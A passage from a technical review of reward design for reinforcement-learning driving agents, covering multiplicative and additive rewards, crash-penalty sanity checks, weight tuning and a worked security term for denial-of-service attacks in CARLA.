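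An attacker may also be able to exploit a sharp switch. A car 19 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has 1.9 seconds before impact. If an attacker adds two metres to the measured distance, the time appears to be 2.1 seconds. An agent that has learned to behave very differently on either side of the threshold could then change its driving sharply in response to a small change in its data. A trained agent also learns to anticipate what comes next, so how sharply its behaviour changes at the threshold has to be tested.

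Taking the worst term suits some parts of driving better than adding the terms. The rebuilt Think2Drive reward, for example, calculates separate target speeds for the speed limit, lights, stop signs and traffic, and uses the lowest. If it averaged them, a clear road would raise the target speed at a red light, even though it doesn't make running the light any safer.

The worst-term rule, applied to whole objectives, picks B, which scores 0.5 against 0.2 for A and C. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward can reproduce this ranking of policies unless the same objective always has the lowest score. One practical weakness of the rule is that it compares scores directly, so a change of units can change which term counts as the worst. Another is that it ignores improvements in the other terms, so (0.5, 0.9) ranks no higher than (0.5, 0.5).

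The *Chebyshev* rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) fixes the second weakness. It measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value and penalises the largest weighted shortfall, plus a small penalty on the sum of all shortfalls to break ties. With an ideal of 1 for both objectives and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.25 for B and 0.4 for A and C, so the rule selects B. In theory it can select any Pareto-optimal policy, but in practice training is less reliable, and the rule also left considerable gaps in the experiments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation test problems, found that a smoothed version handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do, but still struggles when the front is also broken into pieces.

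If the goal is to do well on average over many drives, a weighted sum can even solve the worst-term problem. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns maximizing the lowest score into a search for the right weights. In the example with A, B and C, those weights are equal, and the solution is to mix A and C evenly. This mix again includes drives with short gaps, so the method does not help with a requirement that applies to every drive.

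### Multiplying progress by penalties

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed for their agent, CaRL, multiplies where most driving rewards add:

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route completed in the current step. Each factor p lies between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 while the agent follows its rule. The factors for near misses and speeding were described earlier. A lane-position factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking, and another factor drops to 0 when the agent is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. A comfort factor falls from 1 to 0.5 as the agent breaks more of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning.

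For example, a step that completes 0.05% of the route normally earns 0.05. After a near miss it earns 0.025. If the car is also 4 km/h over the speed limit, it earns 0.0125, and breaking three of the six comfort limits reduces this to about 0.0094.

The episode ends when the agent commits a serious fault: colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds. The final penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other faults. The researchers kept the penalty small so that an untrained agent, which crashes constantly, does not learn to stay parked.

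Multiplication prevents the agent from making up for a lack of progress with good scores elsewhere. A stationary car earns nothing, however well it is positioned, and no agent can collect more than 100 points on a route. But a factor cannot penalise a car while it is stationary, since any fraction of zero is zero. This reward keeps its penalties for discomfort and near misses in force for many steps, so a car that brakes violently to a halt still loses reward after it moves off. The factors also need care at the start of training, because if uncomfortable driving reduced the reward to zero, an untrained agent would receive almost no reward to learn from.

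Discounting makes the deterrent against crashing weaker than the formula suggests. A crash halfway along the route forfeits up to 50 points, but the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 at each step and takes ten steps per second, so progress 30 seconds away counts for only 5% of its value. On a one-kilometre training route at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted value of all future progress is about 4.6 points. The final penalty of 1 therefore matters more than a comparison with the total of 100 suggests.

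In CARLA, the CaRL agent reached a driving score of 64 out of 100. Roach scored 22 and Think2Drive scored 7 in reproductions by Jaeger and colleagues. The recorded rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36 for CaRL and 2.42 for Roach. A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored higher than CaRL, at 73.

The reward accounts for only part of this lead. CaRL trained on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as Roach, and had a longer view of the road ahead. In the smaller comparison described earlier, the best scores under the two rewards were only four points apart, a gap that variation between training runs could explain. The stronger argument for the multiplicative reward is that it still works with the large updates that make training on so much data practical. The reward is simple in that it has only one source of positive reward, though it also has five factors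 and six ways to end an episode.

Results from nuPlan complicate the case for multiplication. Its official score is a weighted average of route completion, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2, multiplied by penalties for faults such as collisions. A drive that scores 90, 100, 100 and 50 on those four measures gets 90.6, or zero if the car causes a crash. CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car with its multiplicative reward. The version with added terms, mentioned earlier, used the official weights and scored 93.9 and 93.1, but it also trained on twice as many samples.

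The additive version did worse in preliminary tests in CARLA, where an agent could stand still and get the full reward for speed, comfort and time-to-collision. In nuPlan the car starts at the speed of a recorded human driver, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops, so the agent does not get stuck standing still. The multiplicative reward needed an addition in nuPlan too. Scenes there last 15 seconds, and agents that could finish early drove aggressively because they had no further reward to lose. The total reward was therefore changed to a weighted sum, with 60% given for continuing without a serious fault and 40% for the original formula.

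How the reward treats a stationary car also matters during an attack, when the car may stop deliberately to limit harm. The additive formula rewards the car for standing still even when nothing is wrong. The multiplicative formula gives no reward while the car waits, and the episode ends after 90 seconds, even if an attack makes it unsafe to continue. Jaeger and colleagues gave their agents correct data about the surrounding traffic and tested no attacks, so their results do not show which formula would work better under attack.

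## Choosing the weights, and how wrong weights show in the driving

A broken-down lorry blocks a narrow road, and a driving agent has to wait behind it. Suppose each step of waiting costs 0.1 points, a crash costs 5 points and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting for n steps then costs

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

The penalty for waiting forever is 10 points, twice the penalty for crashing. The waiting penalty equals the crash penalty after about 69 steps, or seven seconds at ten steps per second. If the agent expects a longer wait, it gets a higher return by driving into the lorry.

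The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. If the lorry has the same small chance of leaving at every step, crashing scores better than waiting once the average wait exceeds 99 steps. If the wait has a known length and the agent earns 10 points when the road clears, waiting is better for up to 138 steps. At this discount factor, a crash penalty above 10 makes waiting the better choice however long it lasts. At 0.999, however, waiting forever loses 100 points, and even with a crash penalty of 11, crashing scores better once the wait exceeds about 117 steps. A designer therefore needs to know the discount factor before choosing the weight on collisions.

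*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses a blocked road as its opening example. It argues that better weights help only partly if the reward ignores near misses.

### How much crash risk do published rewards allow?

Knox and colleagues made a similar comparison for published rewards. They studied 10 of the 19 papers they reviewed in detail, often by writing to the researchers, and could calculate returns for nine. For each of the nine rewards, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would rather leave the car parked, but seven of the nine rewards give the crash the higher return.

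One of the seven comes from a racing game, where road safety doesn't matter. Another, from the paper that introduced CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane. For what Knox and colleagues count as total damage to the car, it subtracts 0.00002 points, which is the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the crash earns 501 points and the parked car earns 0.

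These calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the agents used it. Discounting does not necessarily change the ranking. For example, for an agent that drives through a roundabout, Knox and colleagues give 601.5 points for the crash and −50 for staying parked. Applying that agent's discount factor of 0.99 changes these to roughly 520 and −29.

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of crashing would still make driving worthwhile. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

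G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. For an agent that crosses a junction, the three returns are −1, 0.8 and −10.1, which gives p = 0.835, or about five successes for every crash. The route is 20 metres long and each crash adds half a route, so the break-even rate is one collision per 0.11 km. An agent that averages more than 110 metres between crashes earns more by driving than by staying parked.

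The stricter reward, used by LeTS-Drive, an agent that drives through crowds, has a break-even rate of one collision per 1.02 km. (This reward's crash return is misprinted in the appendix as −515.71. The formula gives about −2,342, which fits the published rate.) The collision penalty grows with the square of the impact speed, which Knox and colleagues took to be 1.35 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the break-even rate would be about one collision per 45 km.

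Human drivers crash far less often. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Knox and colleagues estimate that even the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving over not driving for an agent that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The comparison is rough, since the routes are very short and police records miss minor collisions, but neither problem comes close to explaining the gap. The estimates are of the crash rate each reward permits, and a trained agent may crash more or less often.

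A common defence of small penalties, which Jaeger and colleagues gave for theirs, is that a large penalty can teach an untrained agent to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or gradually raising the collision penalty to its proper value during training. They did not test either suggestion.

The parked-car comparison and the risk calculation are two of their eight sanity checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in this table has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

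| Sanity check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward penalises every lane change, even one that avoids danger |
| A ranking that people would reject | A crash halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| The wrong tolerance for risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked despite a crash every kilometre |
| Loopholes | The agent drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
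| Missing objectives | The reward ignores passengers, so harsh braking costs nothing |
| Redundant terms | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained agent drives well |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor or the step length |

Most of the reviewed rewards fail the first three checks. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

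### Rare accidents and enormous penalties

To hold the agent to the crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco, a designer would have to raise the junction reward's collision penalty from 10 to about 2.2 million while keeping the reward for getting across at 1. The human rate is one crash per 24,800 km, or one per 1.24 million 20-metre crossings.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, gave a general argument for why the accident penalty must be very large. Their example is an agent learning to overtake. A drive with an accident scores −r, and any other drive scores between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes smoothly. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average score by pr. When pr is tiny, the agent can raise its average by driving recklessly and completing more overtakes. Keeping the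 accident probability down to p therefore requires a penalty r much larger than 1/p. For one accident in a billion drives, r must be far above a billion.

Such a penalty makes learning harder because it increases the variance of the return, which is the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return is at most pr + (1 − p) away from zero. So

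variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²

For example, if the probability p of an accident is 1 in 1,000 per drive and the penalty is 10,000, accidents lower the average return by 10, but the return has a variance of about 100,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. Estimating the average to within about one point then takes 100,000 drives, even though two accident-free drives can differ by at most two points. Training is harder still, because the agent must estimate how the average changes when its policy changes. It also needs about 1/p drives, or 1,000 here, on average to have one accident.

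The mathematics is sound, but the penalty needed depends on how much the agent gains by driving recklessly. If reckless driving adds g to the average score and p to the accident probability, the penalty has to exceed roughly g/p. The 1/p in the argument assumes a gain of 1 point. If a careful driver completes nearly as many overtakes, the gain might be 0.02, and a penalty fifty times smaller would be enough.

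Simulated driving has also become much cheaper since 2016. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in under ten days, at less than $5 per million km. Even at the American rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, that distance would include 2,000 crashes. Their agent averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. So collecting enough accidents is no longer a decisive obstacle, at least in simulators that represent traffic as simple objects instead of camera images. But the variance remains, and an agent can't learn from a kind of accident that its simulator never produces.

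Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the reward. In their system, the learned part chooses aims such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a conventional planner finds a path that stays within fixed safety limits. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty for accidents, but still has to set the minimum distance from other cars.

### Tuning by hand

Most designers choose weights by training an agent, watching it drive and changing whatever looks wrong. Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the rewards in their review were designed, and all eight involved some version of this process.

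In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) adjusted the reward for an agent driving on a simulated four-lane highway. The agent could speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on. When they rewarded any positive speed, it learned to avoid collisions but drove too timidly. They then added a large reward for high speed, and the agent only accelerated and soon crashed. After they reduced this reward, the agent learned to change lanes to avoid traffic, but it kept switching between empty lanes. They stopped this by adding a reward for driving in the right-hand lane.

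The final values were −1 for a collision, 0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed, and 0.3 for being in the right-hand lane. The reward for two steps of fast driving still cancels the collision penalty, so the main deterrent is again the loss of future reward. Srinivasan and colleagues give no collision rates for the earlier versions, so their account of how the weights affected the driving is based on observation rather than measurement.

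Bad driving can come from a bad reward or from poor training. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the observed drive with the return of the same drive without the fault. If the faulty drive scores higher, the reward encourages the fault. The constant lane changes on the highway would have scored about the same as staying in one empty lane, so the reward neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

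The speeding is harder to explain. A car that crashes early earns no speed reward for the rest of the 40-second episode, so slowing briefly and then carrying on would probably have scored higher, unless the discount factor was low. The large speed reward may therefore have led training to a policy that was suboptimal even under that reward. Reducing the speed weight can help whether the reward favored speeding or training failed to find the best policy, so a successful fix does not show which problem was present.

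Hand-tuned weights may also suit only the conditions under which they were tuned. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often tune with short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. They also warn that a reward tuned with one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Abouelazm and colleagues add in their 2024 review that the best weights can differ between manoeuvres, and that designers have no intuitive guidelines for finding them. Whoever decides that the car drives well enough makes the value judgement, often without a written standard.

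### Weights by level of importance

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm and colleagues replace most of this tuning with a formula. They put each term on a scale from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 0 for penalties, and give it a weight according to its level:

weight = 0.25^(level − 1)

Progress and the risk of a collision are both level 1, with a weight of 1. Keeping to the desired speed and the lane centre is level 2, with a weight of 0.25, and comfort is level 3, with a weight of 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule is level 0 and deducts one point per step. A collision or reaching the goal ends the episode, and the score for that event, multiplied by 50, replaces all the others. A collision deducts between 25 and 50 points, depending on speed.

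The risk term penalises dangerous situations before a crash. When the agent follows another car, for example, the recommended gap is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the agent's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 4 m/s, this gap is 4.7 metres. The penalty grows as the actual gap shrinks.

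This reward handles the blocked road better than the example at the start of this section. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per step because it is below its desired speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever would cost 12.5 points, half as much as even the gentlest collision. (This leaves out the risk term, which is small if the car stops well back.)

Before comfort and risk are counted, running a red light at top speed scores higher than waiting, even though traffic rules rank above progress. A car that runs the light at the top speed of 6 metres per second loses 1 point for the violation, earns 1 for progress and loses about 0.06 for exceeding the desired speed, for a net loss of about 0.06. A car that waits loses 0.125 points per step. Because a weighted sum lets progress offset a violation, the designer has to check which trade-offs the weights allow.

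The experiment did not expose this problem because it used junctions without traffic lights. The agent chose a target speed and a position in the lane, using a camera and LiDAR, and the researchers tested it at three CARLA junctions that it had not seen in training. They trained agents on three versions of the reward and varied the amount of traffic. Here are the results for half and full traffic density:

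| Terms in the reward | Collisions (half / full) | Left the road (half / full) | Reached the goal (half / full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 42.5% / 61.9% | 23.2% / 16.7% | 34.2% / 21.2% |
| Plus driving style and comfort | 35.5% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 64.0% / 36.3% |
| Plus risk | 19.6% / 38.8% | 7.3% / 12.8% | 73.1% / 48.4% |

The risk term lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across three traffic densities, which the paper reports as 21%. This is a drop of about 42% relative to the collision rate without the risk term. With the risk term, the agent also left the road more often, perhaps because it swerved to keep its distance, and it still crashed in more than a third of the episodes in full traffic.

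The comparison adds terms but never varies the factor of 0.25, so it supports the risk term but provides little evidence about the weighting formula. The designer still makes the value judgements by assigning the levels, the factor and the weight of 50, which Abouelazm and colleagues tuned by experiment. Putting terms on a common scale also involves judgement. The researchers define the maximum jerk as the maximum acceleration divided by the step length, which is 80 m/s³ if a step lasts 0.1 seconds, so a jerk of 8 m/s³ counts as only a tenth of the worst case.

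### Prices and human examples

Money is another way to put objectives on a common scale. Knox and colleagues propose scoring a drive by its expected financial effect on everyone it touches, including people outside the car. Pricing injuries has some precedent, because governments already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, removing that risk would justify a delay of about 35 minutes.

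With this method, the agency that sets the price makes much of the value judgement, but the designer still has to decide whose costs to include and how to price outcomes such as a frightened passenger. Even progress is hard to price. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi that always stops halfway makes as much progress, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

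*Inverse reinforcement learning* finds a reward that would explain examples of driving. In the earlier car-following example, a driver who prefers the roomy policy to the close one must put a weight below 0.8 on speed. Suppose the same driver prefers the roomy policy, which scores 0.8 for both speed and gap, to a slower one that scores 0.6 for speed and 1.0 for gap. The weight on speed must then also be above 0.5. More choices narrow the range further. Because real drivers are inconsistent, practical methods look for the weights that best fit their choices.

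Abouelazm and colleagues (2024) review methods that learn only the weights and methods that learn the entire reward, and note that these methods need a lot of computing power and varied data. When a method learns only the weights, the designer still has to choose the terms. Knox and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that nobody can check a learned reward against the true one if the true one is unknown. They suggest applying their sanity checks to learned rewards as well.

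Recorded driving is also least informative about the safety and security weights, which matter most here. If none of the recorded drivers chose to crash, any sufficiently large collision penalty fits the data. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of drivers responding to a cyberattack, so they can't determine the weight on a security term.

A designer can also use human data without inferring any weights. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes a method called SPICED, in which agents learn by driving among copies of themselves but are also pulled towards a policy that imitates a small set of human drives. The designer must still choose a weight for that pull. In all these methods, part of the value judgement comes from the recorded drivers, along with any habit of speeding they have, and the designer decides whose driving to copy.

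### One policy for many weights

A designer can give the weights to the agent as an input instead of fixing them before training. The agent trains under many sets of weights and learns how to drive under each, so the designer can later change its behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining it.

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, did this for four driving styles (aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency). At the start of each training episode in CARLA, they drew four random weights that added up to 1. The agent received these weights, a camera image with objects coloured by type, and measurements of the car's motion. A fixed core reward covered collisions, staying on the road and progress, so that passengers could change the style without changing the weight on safety.

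They then varied each style weight from 0 to 1 in six steps, with 20 episodes per step. More weight on speed raised the average speed, more weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk, and more weight on comfort reduced speed and jerk. All these differences were statistically significant. In one turn at a junction, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with about 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort.

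The agent was much better at changing style than at driving. It completed 57% of its routes on average and had a driving score of 42 out of 100, even though the task ignored traffic lights. Surmann and colleagues averaged the collision rates over all the style weights, so their results do not show whether the aggressive style crashed more often. Keeping the core reward fixed does not rule this out, because the agent maximises the core and style rewards together. The designer decides how much safety the agent may give up to follow the passenger's chosen style.

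Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also randomised the weights on safety and traffic rules. In their simulator, one network controlled every road user. Each road user had its own random weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying signals and driving smoothly, and could see only its own weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights and a few would drive against the traffic, so the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

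This agent beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, but the researchers changed the scale of training as well as the weights, so the result does not show how much the random weights contributed. The benchmark scores also reflect value judgements. CARLA's score penalises running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not count red-light violations.

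Sisask and colleagues, who used a similar method in Tartu, measured how the weights affected driving. They gave each car random weights between 0 and 1 for hitting another vehicle and for hitting the edge of the road. Cars with a very low road-edge weight hit the edge more often. Above 0.25, avoiding the edge was already clearly worthwhile, and a higher weight made no visible difference, even above 0.5, where hitting the edge also ended the car's drive.

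Collisions between vehicles depended on both cars' collision weights. In 49% of these collisions, at least one car had a weight below 0.1. Only about 19% of pairs should include such a car, so these pairs crashed roughly four times as often as the rest. If one car's weight was low, the other's made little difference, so a well-chosen weight can't fully protect a car from a nearby car with a low one. These figures come from the last tenth of a single training run, without any attacks, but they are unusually direct evidence of how a safety weight changes driving.

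Someone still has to choose the weights used on the road. Sisask and colleagues set nearly all of theirs to the highest values used in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that this approach moves the design work from shaping one reward to searching for a good distribution of weights. According to *CounterPlay*, earlier methods did not use different weights to retry the situations in which a policy failed. Doing so could help show whether the weights or a lack of skill caused the failure.

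Making the weights an input also gives attackers a new target. An attacker who changed the collision weight of a car like those in Tartu from 1 to 0.05 could make it drive as if collisions hardly mattered, without forging any sensor data.

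## Writing a security term: a worked case with denial-of-service attacks

A *security term* is the part of the reward that scores how the agent behaves when it is, or may be, under attack. A designer can score the outcome of an attack, such as whether the car crashes, or the agent's response, such as whether the car slows down. Moradi and colleagues scored the response. They published the payoff for every combination of attack and response, so a reader can calculate which behaviour the term encourages and how different weights would change it.

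### The car, the attacks and the alarm

The agent learned to drive in Town 2, one of CARLA's maps, over about 1,200 training episodes. Each episode had a 20% chance of a denial-of-service attack. At every step, the simulated detector gave either an alarm or an all-clear, and it was right 90% of the time both during attacks and in clean conditions.

Moradi and colleagues trained the agent with PPO. At each step, the agent chooses a steering angle and a throttle setting, and either continues as normal or picks one of two mitigation actions: halving the throttle or using the last valid sensor data. The simulator carries out a mitigation only if the agent's belief is above 0.5. This *execution gate* protects the car against false alarms.

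The driving reward has three terms. The first falls as the car moves away from the lane centre. The second is 1 when the car points along the route and drops steadily to 0 at an angle of 20 degrees. The third is 1 when the car's speed is between 15 and 22 km/h and lower outside that range. An episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the car strays more than 3 metres from the lane centre, exceeds 25 km/h, or stays below 1 km/h for more than ten seconds. Like CaRL's 90-second limit, the low-speed rule penalises a car that waits for an attack to end.

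The total reward is a weighted sum:

R = W₁ × driving reward + W₂ × security term

### What the four payoffs encourage

The security term depends on whether an attack is really under way:

| | The agent mitigates | The agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | +1 | −1 |
| No attack | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Moradi and colleagues do not calculate how sure of an attack the agent should be before it responds, but the answer for a single step follows from their payoffs. If the agent's belief is b, the average payoffs are

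mitigating: b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−0.5) = 1.5b − 0.5

doing nothing: b × (−1) + (1 − b) × 0.1 = 0.1 − 1.1b

Mitigating gives a higher expected reward when 2.6b is greater than 0.6, so the agent should mitigate when its belief b is above 0.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.23. Under the security term alone, it should therefore mitigate even when it thinks there is a 75% chance that nothing is wrong.

Only two differences in the table affect this threshold. Ignoring an attack scores 2 points less than responding to it, and responding to a false alarm scores 0.6 less than doing nothing. In general,

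threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. Whenever a missed attack costs more, it is lower.

In *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation*, Anwer, Faroog and colleagues (2026) also penalise a missed attack more than a false alarm, and give no penalty for a correct decision. Their agent defends a network of vehicles and roadside radio units rather than driving a vehicle. It can let traffic through, raise an alert, drop messages, isolate a vehicle, make it prove its identity again, or move work to another roadside unit. The researchers also penalise delay, lost messages and overloaded roadside units, which discourages the agent from responses that damage the network.

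In the driving study, an agent that always responds correctly receives a security reward of 1 per step during an attack and 0.1 per step otherwise. This difference does no harm while the simulator schedules attacks at random, but the agent could exploit it if its own driving affected whether the system recorded an attack.

Subtracting 1 from both payoffs in the attack row and 0.1 from both in the other row would remove the bonus. The payoffs would then be 0 and −2 during an attack and −0.6 and 0 without one, and the threshold would stay at 0.23. However, an agent that often responds wrongly would receive only penalties from this term, which could make ending the episode early more attractive, as with the lorry that blocks the road.

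### How the driving weight can cancel the security term

Slowing down can also reduce the driving reward. Suppose it costs Δ points of driving reward in the current step. The weighted gain from the security term, W₂(2.6b − 0.6), then has to exceed W₁Δ. Rearranging gives

threshold = (0.6 + (W₁ ÷ W₂) × Δ) ÷ 2.6

Here are the thresholds for two values of Δ and four pairs of weights, all chosen for illustration:

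| Driving weight / security weight | Threshold if Δ = 0.1 | Threshold if Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.27 |

A belief cannot exceed 1, so in the bottom right case the agent never slows down, even when it is certain of an attack. Slowing down would add 0.2 weighted points from the security term but subtract 0.27 from the driving reward. When Δ is 0.3, the agent never slows down at any driving weight above about 0.87.

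Moradi and colleagues do not give the values of their weights. They say only that the driving weight is the larger one, which fits each of the last three rows. Their introduction describes the weighting as adaptive, but their formula has two fixed weights. The published description could therefore describe either an agent that responds to weak evidence or one that never slows down.

The size of Δ depends on the car's speed. A car that slows from 22 to 15 km/h loses no points, because the speed term is 1 throughout that range. The study does not specify how the term falls below 15 km/h, but if it falls in proportion to speed, a car that slows to 10.5 km/h loses 0.3 points per step.

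So far the calculation has looked only one step ahead, but slowing down during an attack can also prevent a later penalty. Let c be the average driving reward that slowing down saves per step if an attack is really under way. The threshold becomes

threshold = (0.6 + (W₁ ÷ W₂) × Δ) ÷ (2.6 + (W₁ ÷ W₂) × c)

For example, avoiding a 3% risk of the 10-point penalty for leaving the lane saves 0.3 points. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a Δ of 0.3, the threshold falls from 1.27 to 0.62, so the agent slows down when it is fairly sure of an attack. So whether a small security weight is enough depends on how dangerous the attacks are to the car's driving, which a designer has to measure.

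### From alarms to a belief

The agent's belief starts at 0.2, the share of episodes with an attack. Each signal then updates it by Bayes' rule:

new belief = (probability of the signal during an attack × old belief) ÷ overall probability of the signal

After one alarm, the belief is (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.69. After one all-clear instead, it is (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.03. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by nine and an all-clear divides them by nine, so one of each brings the belief back to 0.2. Two alarms in a row raise it to 0.95.

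The security term's payoffs favour mitigation when the belief is above 0.23, but the simulator's execution gate allows it only above 0.5, which would be the right threshold if both mistakes carried the same penalty. With a 90% accurate alarm, this difference has no effect because the belief never falls between 0.23 and 0.5. It takes values such as 0.03, 0.2, 0.69 and 0.95.

With a 70% accurate alarm, one alarm raises the belief to 0.37. At that belief, the security term favours choosing a mitigation action, but the simulator does not carry it out. The payoff depends on the action selected, so the agent is rewarded for a response that never happens. The car also loses no speed, so the driving reward no longer discourages the choice. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the Δ of 0.3 and no later savings, the agent would choose to slow down at a belief of 0.37, when the choice has no effect on the car,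 but not at 0.95, when the car would slow down.

After a single alarm, the belief falls in this gap if the detector's accuracy is between about 55% and 80%. Accuracies in this range are realistic for some attacks. Anwer and colleagues report that their detector found 98.5% of the attacks in the vehicle-network dataset ROAD but only 62.6% of those in another, VeReMi. On a third, CAN-MIRGU, its overall accuracy was 80.3%. A designer can close the gap by rewarding only mitigation that the simulator carries out, or by setting the gate at the threshold that the payoffs imply.

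The simulated alarm is also easier to interpret than a real one, because its errors are independent of one another. In an episode without an attack, the chance that alarms ever outnumber all-clears is only one in nine, and after about ten readings the agent can almost always tell whether there is an attack. On the road, a loose cable could trigger the same false alarm at every step. The formula would count ten such alarms as ten separate pieces of evidence and push the agent's estimated probability of an attack close to 1.

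Another weakness is that the agent is slow to recognize attacks that start partway through a drive. The general belief formula that Moradi and colleagues quote includes the chance that the hidden state changes between steps, but their formula for attacks leaves it out. After 100 clean steps, the all-clears typically outnumber the alarms by 80. If an attack then begins, the agent needs about another 100 steps before its belief that it is under attack passes 0.5. If the formula included a 1% chance at each step that an attack begins and then continues, two alarms in a row would raise the belief to 0.51, however long the car had been driving. The omission is harmless if every simulated attack lasts for the whole episode, but Moradi and colleagues don't specify when attacks begin.

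The starting belief needs lowering before the agent is used on the road, where attacks are presumably much rarer than one drive in five. If one drive in 10,000 contained an attack, the belief should start at 0.0001, and a single alarm would raise it to only 0.0009. The agent would then need five more alarms than all-clears to pass the execution gate. An agent that still started from 0.2 would respond needlessly in about one clean drive in nine, compared with one in 59,000 for an agent that started from 0.0001.

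Frequent attacks still make sense in training. With one attack in 10,000 drives, the security term would penalize an agent that ignored every attack by an average of only 0.0002 points per step, which is too little to learn from.

### Two responses with the same payoff

Slowing down and driving on old data earn the same security reward, so the agent can learn which to use only from the driving reward. Driving on old data has an immediate advantage because the car keeps its speed. On a straight, empty road, this may be fine for a second or two.

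On a bend, by contrast, a car steering by old data soon drifts off its line. At 20 km/h it covers 5.6 metres per second. If it enters a bend with a radius of 20 metres while still steering by data from the straight, it is about 0.8 metres off its line after one second and 2.9 metres off after two, and the episode ends at 3 metres. An agent can learn to avoid this because the penalty for leaving the lane follows soon afterwards. But when a pedestrian is missing from the old data, the listed driving terms contain no penalty from which the agent could learn to slow down.

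The action for slowing down also has a loophole, because it halves a throttle that the agent sets itself. An agent that needs a throttle of 0.3 to hold its speed can set it to 0.6 and choose to slow down at the same time. It then drives exactly as before and collects the full point for mitigation. This works whenever the car needs no more than half throttle, and nothing in the published reward discourages it. Moradi and colleagues do not report the car's speed during attacks, which would show whether the trained agent does this.

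Rewarding the effect of a response, rather than the choice of an action, would avoid both problems. For example, the term could reward a lower speed or a longer distance to the vehicle ahead during an attack. The designer would then have to decide how much slowing is enough in each situation, which the present term does not require.

### Training curves without a comparison

The distance the car covered per episode rose from about 11 metres at the start of training to nearly 90 metres by the 1,200th episode. Episode length rose from 3 seconds to 30, then settled at about 20. The average distance from the lane centre grew from about 0.2 to nearly 0.4 metres, with one spike of 0.75.

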